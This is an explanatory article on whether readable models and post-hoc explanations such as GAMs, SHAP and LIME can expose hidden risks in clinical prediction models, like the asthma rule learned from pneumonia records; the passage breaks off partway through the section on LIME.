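# Can Explanations of Medical Prediction Models Reveal Hidden but Foreseeable Risks?

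## What makes a risk in a clinical prediction model hidden yet foreseeable?

A medical prediction model is a program fitted to the records of past patients that outputs a risk, a diagnosis or a recommendation for a new one. Some models detect a present condition, such as a collapsed lung on an X-ray, and others estimate the chance of a future event, such as death within a month. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone and add that very few prediction models of any kind reach routine use. Those in use still affect many people, since 65% of US hospitals used tools built on prediction models in 2023 (Nong and colleagues, cited in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, 2026).

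A model can do well on the standard tests and still have learned a pattern that would hurt patients. People want to explain these models partly in the hope that a doctor who sees such a pattern will recognize the danger. How reasonable that hope is depends a good deal on the kind of danger.

### Fitting a model and scoring it

To build a model that predicts death in hospital, developers start with a table in which each row is a past admission. The columns hold data such as age, blood pressure, diagnoses and test results, and the last column, the label, records whether the patient died. The fitting procedure adjusts the numbers in a formula, step by step, until the predicted risks are as close as possible, on average, to what happened. The procedure does not distinguish medical causes of death from anything else in the table that is correlated with dying.

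A flexible enough formula can more or less memorise the data it was fitted to. Developers therefore fit the model on some patients and score it on others, which is called a held-out test. Collins and colleagues advise against the simplest version, a single random split, because it wastes data. They prefer resampling, which repeats the fitting and scoring on many different draws from the data. They also object to calling the two parts of a split "independent", since both come from the same source. For hidden risks, this matters more than the wasted data, because anything odd about a hospital's records will appear in both parts.

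The usual score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also called the AUROC or c statistic). It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. If two patients died and three survived, there are six such pairs, and a model that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not on why the model ranked patients that way or what a doctor would do with the predictions.

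There is a further catch, which is that the outcomes in the table are outcomes under care. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, set this out formally. In slightly different notation, let $\pi_0(t \mid x)$ be the probability that doctors used to give treatment $t$ to patients with features $x$, and let $Y_t$ be the outcome a patient would have under treatment $t$. Then the risk that the model estimates is

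$$p_0(Y=1 \mid x) = \sum_t \pi_0(t \mid x)\, p(Y_t = 1 \mid x)$$

which is the risk averaged over the treatments that doctors chose in the past. If the model's advice changes who gets treated, $\pi_0$ no longer holds, and the estimate no longer describes what will happen to the patient.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy and reserves it for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The model predicts survival quite well, but the centre uses it to treat the wrong patients. The paper's general result is that good performance on historical data, even in external validation on data from elsewhere, doesn't guarantee that acting on a model will help. The setting is simplified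 (one yes-or-no feature, and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody), but it is enough to show that no such guarantee exists.

### Hidden, and foreseeable in two senses

A hidden risk is a way a model can cause harm that its accuracy on held-out data does not show. Apart from its legal meanings, "foreseeable" can mean two things. In the strong sense, a competent clinician could name the risk before any model was fitted. In the weak sense, the clinician would not have thought of the risk but would recognise the pattern as dangerous once shown it.

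*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) contains an example of each. The first is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays, with an AUC of 0.994. When a radiologist labelled the test images by type of fracture, the model proved to have caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Any radiologist could have named that risk beforehand. The second model detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who are untreated and whose lives are in danger. Nobody had planned to test the model on patients without a drain, but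 a radiologist who sees the pattern will know why it is bad.

The need for an explanation depends on whether a clinician can name the risk in advance or only recognise it when she sees it. If she can name it, the developers can test for it directly, for example by collecting images of subtle fractures and counting how many the model misses. An explanation might save them some trouble or help them understand why the model fails, but they could manage without it. If she can only recognise the risk, she has to be shown the pattern first. An explanation might show it to her, but so might a set of misread X-rays, which is what worked for the chest drains.

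To reveal a hidden but foreseeable risk, an explanation has to describe what the model really computes in terms that a clinician would connect with harm. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction*, write that clinicians can often identify the wrong features a model has picked up. That may well be true, but whether an explanation shows clinicians those features is a separate problem.

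### Kinds of hidden risk

Confounding by treatment follows directly from the formula above. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fever kills 2% of ordinary patients and would kill 10% of patients with sickle cell disease if they had to wait, but emergency departments give those patients antibiotics at once and only 1% of them die. The records reflect the 1%, so a model fitted to them predicts that patients with sickle cell disease are at lower risk from a fever. The held-out patients got the same prompt antibiotics, so this prediction improves the model's test score. If a hospital then uses the model to decide who can wait, patients with sickle cell disease will wait, and 10% of them will die. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a very similar problem with asthma in a pneumonia model. A specialist who thought hard about how her hospital treats fevers might name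 the risk in advance, and most doctors would at least recognise it.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to it. For example, a tuberculosis model might learn to read the corner stamp of the only clinic in the region that treats tuberculosis. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes pneumonia models that relied on the metal tokens that different hospitals leave in their chest X-rays. It explains that fitting minimises the average error, so a model will use a token that is easier to pick up than a diseased lung and predicts the label about as well. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists, among other known failures, a melanoma model influenced by surgeons' pen marks on the skin. Shortcuts also occur outside images,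 and *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) mentions documentation habits and treatment patterns in health records, clinical notes and heart traces. Clinicians know in general that shortcuts exist, but they can usually recognise the one a given model has found only once they see it.

Medical records also reflect doctors' suspicions, because doctors order many tests only for patients who look ill. A model could learn that a blood culture taken at three in the morning signals danger, and then rate a patient as safe because nobody has yet thought to order one. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether the test had been ordered was associated with the patient's odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. They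 compared the timing of the order with the result for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) fitted models to nearly 43 million hospital stays using only demographic and admission details and the first day's charges, which show what staff did but contain no test results or vital signs. The AUC for death in hospital was 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model with access to full records. The two models covered different patients, and the comparison shows only that the full-record model could get most of its score from doctors' behaviour, not that it does. The paper also points out that when a doctor orders a test because she fears something serious and the result comes back normal, a model that relies on such orders still reports a high risk.

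In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sepsis alert from the records company Epic. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When evaluators left out predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. In an evaluation of an updated version, which used a different cut-off, the AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so the problem is not inherent to sepsis models. Yang and colleagues warn that such a drop does not measure exactly how much the model relied on doctors' judgement, because the cut-off also changes which patients remain in the test.

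Where the data include very few patients of some kind, the model is close to guessing about them. For example, if the records include only four people over 100, all of whom happened to survive, the model could rate centenarians as safer than people of 80. The test set might include only one more centenarian, so this error would hardly change the AUC. Ordinary patients can be scarce in the data too. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that among patients who had received anaesthesia, those in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first, the healthiest. A developer who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore end up with few healthy ones.

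An average can conceal poor performance in a small subgroup. If a model is right for 90% of 9,800 patients and for half of another 200 who are on dialysis, it is right for 89.2% overall, and someone who saw only that figure would have no reason to worry about the dialysis patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such test results "falsely reassuring". The kinds of hidden risk overlap. The chest drain, for example, is a shortcut, and the patients without one are a subgroup that the average conceals.

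### Risks that nobody could foresee

Some failures are hidden without being foreseeable in either sense. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays with an accuracy of 0.87. An algorithm sorted the 22,281 test images into 15 groups. In the worst group the accuracy was 0.61, because the model reported an enlarged heart for nearly everyone in it. Using a dataset with more than 80 recorded attributes, the researchers then looked for what each group had in common, and they often found something, such as side views or pacemakers. But two groups, both full of patients with tubes and other support devices, differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the model detected, and the researchers could not find out why.

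In a case like that, a clinician can see that the model does worse on one group of X-rays than on another, but the groups look alike to her. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) attributes some failures to properties of the image signal that no clinical log records. An explanation in medical terms can't help much if the cause has no medical name. But Bissoto and colleagues suggest giving the unexplained groups to specialists, who might still find the missing attribute. Others could then foresee the risk.

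### What counts as an explanation, and who gets it

An interpretable model is one whose full calculation a person can read. A common design uses a separate curve to convert each patient feature, such as age or blood pressure, into points, then adds up the points. A black-box model, such as a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, is too complex for anyone to follow, so researchers apply a separate method after training to explain its behaviour. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which assign each input feature or pixel a contribution to a prediction.

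The line between the two is not always clear. Lipton points out that a very long list of rules may be harder to understand than a small neural network. He also notes that a readable number is not always interpretable, because a model may link vaccination with more flu or with less, depending on whether it also includes old age. Still, an interpretable model can be read directly, whereas a post-hoc explanation is a separate description that can be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes, and its plausibility is how reasonable it looks to an expert. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, since a tidy medical story may have little to do with the calculation. An unfaithful explanation can miss a fault or point to one the model doesn't have.

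Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model, and for the invented fever model it would show that sickle cell disease lowers the predicted risk. A local explanation describes a single prediction. It might show the same thing for a feverish patient with sickle cell disease, but it might well show no problem for patients without the disease.

Before a hospital uses a model, developers and clinicians have time to inspect it and can ask for global explanations. If they find that sickle cell disease counts as protective, they can change the model or refuse to use it. Later, a clinician who receives the model's advice about one patient usually gets a local explanation, if any, and has perhaps a minute to notice that something is wrong and overrule the advice. Someone may also tell the patient how the model reached its advice or what its known dangers are, but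 few patients could look at a list of feature weights and see that one has the wrong sign. An explanation is mostly useful to patients if somebody else has already recognised the risk and describes it in plain words.

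## What can a model that clinicians can read reveal?

In the mid-1990s, a large research project found the best-known hidden risk in a medical prediction model while comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for people who don't need a hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project came to reject its most accurate models.

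### The asthma rule

Those models were neural networks. On one of the project's datasets they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight per feature. The project also tested a method that produced rules a person could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than those without. This was true of the records, though any doctor would find it absurd. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

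Nobody had seen this fault in the neural networks because nobody could read them. The researchers inferred that if the rules had picked up the pattern, the networks must have too. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing the asthma column or refitting the networks without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't find out what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got prompt, aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned to send them home. So the project used logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

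The researchers didn't show that the networks had a second dangerous pattern, so it's hard to say whether the decision would have helped or harmed patients. The inference about asthma was better supported, since the pattern was in the data and any accurate model would benefit from using it. A readable model can therefore expose a problem in the data even if a hospital plans to use a different model, as long as the readable one is flexible enough to capture it.

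The part about intensive care is an interpretation, though a plausible one. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) report in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* that one of the project's datasets covers only patients admitted to 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Asthmatics may therefore have died less often partly because doctors admitted them with milder pneumonia than other patients. Either way, the researchers most needed to know how patients would fare at home, and the records included nobody treated there.

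### Right for forecasting, wrong for triage

Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to every asthmatic with pneumonia, and 6% of them die, while 25% would die if the hospital sent them home. Among other pneumonia patients, 11% die. A model fitted to these records predicts a 6% risk of death for asthmatics. As with the fever model described earlier, the model passes its tests because the held-out patients received the same care. It would also pass at a second hospital that treats these patients the same way.

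Now the hospital starts to send home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. Of the next 1,000 asthmatics, 250 die where 60 would have died before, which is 190 extra deaths. In the notation used earlier for risk under past treatment, $\pi_0(\text{intensive care} \mid \text{asthma}) = 1$, so the model estimates

$$p(Y_{\text{intensive care}} = 1 \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.06$$

whereas the decision depends on $p(Y_{\text{home}} = 1 \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.25$. People who think that proper validation makes explanations unnecessary could reply that a trial of the model in use would expose the difference, but such a trial would have to send some asthmatics home.

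The same model would be sound for forecasting deaths under existing care. If the hospital expects 1,000 asthmatics next year and wants to know how many will die, 60 is the right answer, and a "corrected" model that predicted 250 would be far too high. A clinician therefore can't judge the asthma term without knowing which decision the model will guide.

It was also partly luck that the asthma rule looked absurd. Suppose that otherwise similar patients without asthma died at a rate of 5% instead of 11%. Asthmatics, at 6%, would then appear to be at slightly higher risk, as a doctor would expect, and nobody reading the model would have a reason to object. The hospital would still send them home, and 190 more of them would still die. Reading a model exposes confounding by treatment most clearly when the treatment has more than cancelled the added risk. If the treatment has only reduced that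 risk, the reader would have to notice that the model's estimate of it is too small, even though it has the right sign.

### One curve per feature

Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new kind of readable model to 14,199 of its patients, of whom 10.86% had died. Each patient had 46 features, from age and asthma to blood tests and X-ray findings. The model was a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, which has the form

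$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the baseline. Each $f_j$, called a shape function, is a curve that converts the value of one feature into an amount to add to the log-odds. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features and can be shown as a heat map. Without the pairs, the model is a plain generalized additive model, or GAM, and if every curve is also a straight line, it is logistic regression. SHAP and other post-hoc methods can draw similar-looking curves for a black box, but a GAM calculates its predictions directly from its curves.

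The fitting procedure builds each curve from many small decision trees. It then searches for pairs of features that account for some of the remaining error. Here it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, bringing the model to 56 terms. The researchers repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients to give each curve error bars. A popular version of this method is called the explainable boosting machine.

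A reader can follow a prediction by hand. A death rate of 10.86% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient is otherwise average, the total is about −0.75, or a risk of 32%. According to Lengerich and colleagues, a history of asthma lowers the odds of death in these data by 20%, which takes about 0.22 off the log-odds and lowers the predicted risk to 27%. The same change in log-odds can change the risk by different amounts for different patients, so the curves need to be read with care. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the risk from 1.8% to 4.7% for one patient and from 27% to 50% for another.

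The model lost no accuracy on this dataset. The second column below shows results from a much larger model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

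Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are too complex to read. The scores of all the pneumonia models are within 0.015 of each other, so what the researchers saw in the curves is more interesting than the differences in score.

Caruana and colleagues saw the asthma effect again, along with two similar effects that the 1990s project had missed. A history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease. Lengerich and colleagues put the reductions in the odds at more than 30% and 18%, respectively. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier and more aggressive care. If further investigation confirmed this, they would remove or redraw the model's terms for these conditions.

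Other curves showed oddities in how hospitals had kept their records. The database coded a missing blood urea nitrogen test as zero, and the predicted risk was low at zero, presumably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look well. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, and no patient turned out to have a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The entry was zero for 91% of patients, which meant "normal" or "not measured". If a hospital entered a normal heart rate of 75, the model would receive a value that was absent from its training data. The risk also appeared to drop after the age of 100, where there were very few patients and wide error bars. A clinician could spot all of these problems in the plots but not in an AUC.

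### Searching the curves for traces of treatment

Lengerich and colleagues turned this kind of reading into a systematic search. Doctors often start a treatment when a blood value passes a round number. If the untreated risk rises smoothly with the blood value and the treatment works, the observed risk rises up to that threshold and then falls. In simulations, the risk curve showed a sudden jump when doctors strictly followed a badly placed threshold, and a hump when they followed it more loosely.

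Their program fits a GAM and examines each curve in turn. To test for a jump, it replaces the step with a straight ramp between the neighbouring points and compares how well the two versions account for the deaths:

$$T = \log P(Y \mid X, f) - \log P(Y \mid X, \tilde f)$$

where $f$ is the curve with the jump and $\tilde f$ the curve with the ramp. A large positive $T$ favours the jump. To test for a reversal, the program records whether each segment of the curve goes up or down and looks for the place where the direction changes. It keeps only humps, because a valley usually just marks the healthy range, with danger on both sides. Resampling the patients shows which findings are unstable.

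The researchers applied the method to three successive versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital. In all three, the risk of death rises once blood sodium exceeds the healthy range of 135–145 milliequivalents per litre but starts to fall at 150. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest version, the risk shows a similar reversal for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. It is highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and drops sharply above that. A triage model fitted to these records would give some of the sickest patients a lower priority than less ill patients.

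The findings are more convincing than the asthma story because the newest version of the database also records treatments. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients whose sodium was around the level where the risk starts to fall. The use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. This overlap doesn't prove that the treatment caused the drop in risk. Some patients with very high creatinine, for example, may have been on dialysis for years and come to intensive care for another reason. Lengerich and colleagues accept that only prospective studies could establish the cause.

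The search would also miss the most famous case, asthma. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its "curve" has only two points, which can't form a hump. A person would still have to look at the term and see that it has the wrong sign.

### Clinicians at work on the curves

Researchers have tested only on a small scale whether clinicians can do this reliably. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained a GA2M to predict death in hospital and showed plots of eight of its terms to twelve doctors at a German university hospital. A separate team had picked the terms so that four agreed with medical knowledge and four contradicted it. After watching a ten-minute video, the doctors correctly answered 83% of yes-or-no questions about the plots, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They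 typically felt "certain" that they had understood.

The researchers then asked whether each term should stay in the model, and the doctors hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.01. Some doctors kept most terms and meant to treat the model's output with caution, while others accepted only what matched their knowledge. This complicates the idea that a risk is foreseeable if a competent clinician would recognise it once shown the pattern, because the answer may depend on which clinician one asks. However, the doctors were asked only about keeping terms, which is different from judging whether a term could kill someone, and they might agree more readily about a term as blatant as the one for asthma.

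Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, report an inspection of a model at the same hospital. The model predicted which patients would need intensive care again or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed its 85 terms in four hours, about three minutes per term. They found problems with 33 terms and removed 18.

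Their most useful finding concerned a test of how fast blood clots. The model treated certain slow clotting times as a sign of low risk. From plots of how many patients had each value, the team realised that the hospital had changed how it measured clotting in 2019. The old pattern would not hold for new patients, so they removed all five terms based on the test. They also judged that 13 terms contradicted medical knowledge. One of these, for example, assigned a higher risk to a middling share of red cells in the blood than to a lower share.

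The most common complaint, made about 17 terms, was that nobody could work out what the term meant. These included all five pair terms, which ranked as the five most important in the model. One of them combined age with how much the blood's acid balance had varied over three days. The team could read its heat map but couldn't say what it implied for a patient. They said they tended to make up explanations without clear evidence, and that the less they understood a term, the more they trusted that the algorithm had found something real. An inspection like this could easily miss a dangerous term that is also hard to understand.

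The AUC was 0.681 before the researchers added five pair terms, 0.646 after they added them, and 0.680 after the inspection, when they removed the pairs and 13 other terms. Dropping the pairs therefore accounts for the whole gain from the inspection, though the researchers take it as a sign that the model now generalises better. Removing the 13 other terms made practically no difference to the AUC. It may still have made future patients safer, but a test on past patients can't show whether it did.

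Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program that lets users redraw a model's curves on a screen. Users can flatten, smooth or delete a stretch of a curve, or force it to rise steadily, and the program immediately shows how the change affects accuracy and which patients it affects. A physician on the team used it on a model of sepsis in children. The model's temperature curve had a peak at 96°F, which the physician removed because there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because of treatment. The physician flattened the dip for fear that doctors would think children in that range were healthier than they were.

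The team also edited the pneumonia model, setting the effect of asthma to zero and raising the predicted risk for patients over 100 to that of slightly younger patients. The second change affected 28 patients in the sample and led the model to misclassify two survivors, lowering overall accuracy by 0.0004. The demonstration is encouraging, but the physicians were members of the research team, and the seven outsiders who tried the program were data scientists working on a loan model. The outsiders also disagreed: several thought one surprising stretch of a curve made sense, but two of those changed it anyway.

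### What the curves can leave out

The plotted curve in a GAM shows exactly how the model uses a feature, but it may still be wrong about the patients. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) fitted GAMs to ten datasets with several algorithms. The four best algorithms had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, yet they could produce very different curves for the same feature.

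One example is a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Doctors seldom take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The tree-based algorithm showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which makes the problem easy to spot. An algorithm that draws only smooth curves couldn't show that drop, so it bent the whole curve between 300 and 600. This underestimated the risk for patients whose measurements were actually in that range and made the problem much harder to notice.

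Tree-based algorithms make the opposite mistake and draw jumps that don't exist. On real intensive-care data, they drew dips in risk at systolic blood pressures of about 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to treatment thresholds. They then generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve and fitted the models again. The tree-based models still drew a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225, although the true curve had neither. Lengerich and colleagues rely on the same family of algorithms, and resampling won't remove an error that the algorithm makes on every sample. A jump at a round number is therefore a reason to check the treatment records, but it is weak evidence without them.

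Correlated features cause a different problem, because an effect can move from one curve to another. In the 2020 study by Hegselmann and colleagues, the model had one curve for the total Glasgow Coma Scale, a consciousness score that is the sum of three parts, and further curves for the parts. A doctor who looked at only one of these curves would misjudge how the score affected the prediction. Chang and colleagues found that algorithms which favour few features can leave the curve for race almost flat while other features carry the same information. In a dataset on reoffending, such a model was about as accurate overall as one that used more features, but its error was 6% higher for Asian defendants, of whom there were only 31. A model with a flat curve for race or sex may therefore still use that information through other features.

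A model can also be too large to inspect in full. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues has 4,456 terms. At three minutes a term, a team would need about 223 hours, or more than five working weeks, to read them all. The researchers instead looked at the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. For one patient, these were drugs that pointed to aggressive chemotherapy. That makes medical sense, but a local explanation like this reveals little about other patients. The researchers also suggest sorting terms by importance. Sorting by average importance would put a rare disease near the bottom of the list, however inaccurate the model is for people who have it. One of the other measures they propose, the largest effect a term can have on any single patient, would be better for finding hidden risks.

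A fault in the label may not show up in any curve. Wang and colleagues trained their sepsis model to predict whether a child received treatment for sepsis. If doctors overlooked sepsis in some children and didn't treat them, the records list those children as not having it. The model could then repeat the doctors' oversights even though every curve looked medically sensible.

Images are harder still, because an X-ray has no columns such as age or sodium. Fitting one curve per pixel would produce curves that mean nothing to a radiologist, because the same pixel may fall on a rib in one patient and on the lung in the next. Some researchers build networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples and add up the similarities. A radiologist can see which example the network matched, but another neural network computes the similarities, and she can't read it.

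### Repairs that the data cannot supply

A bad term is easy to delete once a clinician has found it. Each curve in a GA2M averages zero over the training patients, so deleting the asthma term makes the model treat asthmatics as average in that respect and leaves the other terms unchanged. Removing the asthma column and refitting the model is riskier, because the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease could then include part of the asthma effect, making the fault harder to see.

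Deleting the term only partly repairs the model, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented hospital, it raises the typical asthmatic's prediction from 6% to about 11%, which is enough for admission but far below the 25% who would die at home. A young asthmatic with no other problems might still get a prediction under 8% and be sent home. To correct the risk, someone would have to change the term so that asthma adds about one point to the log-odds. They couldn't estimate that number from the records, which contain no asthmatics who went home. It would have to come from other studies or from a doctor's judgement about what untreated asthma does to a patient with pneumonia.

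### Rudin's argument and the price in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for using readable models from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then be equivalent to the black box and could replace it. She also denies that readable models must be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. If many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. For some high-stakes decisions, she would forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs as well.

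For tables of patient data, the evidence mostly supports her on accuracy. Across the ten datasets of Chang and colleagues, the best GAM and the best black box had the same average AUC, 86.6%. There were exceptions, such as one set of intensive-care records where random forests reached 86.0% and the best GAM reached 83.5%. Models can lose more accuracy when developers shrink them so that people have time to read them. In the 2020 study by Hegselmann and colleagues, a GA2M with 714 features matched the best neural network, with AUCs of 0.872 and 0.870. A version cut to 34 features for human inspection scored 0.850. So a model that is readable in principle can match a black box's accuracy but be too long for anyone to read.

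Rudin's point that many models can fit equally well also limits what a clinician can learn from reading one of them. If several readable models are equally accurate but their curves disagree, inspecting one tells her what that model will do, which is what she needs to know to reject it, but much less about whether it describes the patients correctly. It would make sense to fit several models and look most closely at where their curves differ.

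Both sides of the dispute usually measure accuracy on patients who received the old care, which puts a safe model at a disadvantage. In the invented hospital, raising the asthmatics' predicted risk from 6% to 25% would prevent 190 deaths per 1,000 asthmatics but worsen the model's test score, because only 6% of the asthmatics in the test data died. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy from using a readable model may therefore come from correcting it.

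## How do post-hoc explanations work, and what faults have they exposed?

A hospital may still have to use a black-box model, because the model analyzes images or because a company sells it in no other form. Post-hoc methods explain such a model's predictions without changing the model. Some run it on many altered inputs and compare the outputs, and others use its internal numbers. The explanation can be a list of scores, a heatmap, an altered photograph or a set of old patient records, and which faults a clinician can spot depends a good deal on its form.

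### Dividing up a prediction with SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature a share of the credit for one prediction. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. As *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains, the players are the patient's features, and the payout is the difference between the prediction for this patient and the average prediction.

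The calculation starts from the average prediction, as if one knew nothing about the patient. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. The change can depend on which features came before, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. For feature $i$, this gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

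Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is a set of features that come before $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have this patient's values and the rest vary as they do among other patients. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing credit for a prediction among features has three desirable properties, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Roughly, the average prediction and the attributions must add up to the patient's prediction, a missing feature must get an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. None of these properties involves medical knowledge, so SHAP satisfies them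 even when a model uses features that it should never have used.

An exact calculation is rarely practical. The pneumonia model described earlier has 46 features, which can form about 70 trillion sets, so software has to approximate. The general-purpose approximation method, Kernel SHAP, treats the features as independent, so it may run the model on patients who could not exist, such as a pregnant 80-year-old.

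### The asthma term in a SHAP display

Suppose that an additive model of pneumonia deaths contains the asthma effect, so that a history of asthma multiplies the odds of death by 0.8. On the log-odds scale, that is −0.223. Suppose also that 10% of patients have asthma. In an additive model, asthma changes the output by the same amount whichever features come first, so every order gives the same answer and the long sum reduces to a subtraction:

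$$\phi_{\text{asthma}} = f_{\text{asthma}}(x) - \overline{f}_{\text{asthma}}, \qquad \overline{f}_{\text{asthma}} = 0.1 \times (-0.223) \approx -0.022$$

The attribution is about −0.20 (−0.223 + 0.022) for a patient with asthma and about +0.02 (0 + 0.022) for everyone else.

This explanation is perfectly faithful, but a clinician could easily miss the fault because software often displays only the features with the largest attributions. An asthmatic patient's largest attributions might be +0.90 for blood urea, +0.60 for breathing rate, +0.45 for blood pressure, +0.35 for age and −0.25 for temperature. Asthma would come sixth, so a display of the top five would leave it out. For the 90% of patients without asthma, the feature's attribution is only 0.02, which would be near the bottom of almost any list.

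Ranking features by their average size over all patients doesn't help much either. The average for asthma is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.04, so asthma would rank below a feature that changes every patient's log-odds by a trivial 0.05.

A plot of all the patients makes the fault much easier to find. Each row is a feature, and each dot in the row is a patient, positioned by the attribution and coloured by the feature's value. With 1,000 patients, the asthma row has 100 dots of one colour at −0.20 and 900 of another at +0.02. A doctor looking at that row can see that asthma always lowers the predicted risk. But these plots, too, often include only the highest-ranked features, so someone searching for hidden risks should ask for all 46 rows.

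### Fitting a simple model around one patient

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model that only has to imitate the black box for patients similar to the one in question. The simple model is called a local surrogate. The software first makes many altered copies of the patient's record, for example with a different age or without asthma, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a short linear formula $g$ to the black box's outputs $f$, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the real patient $x$:

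$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

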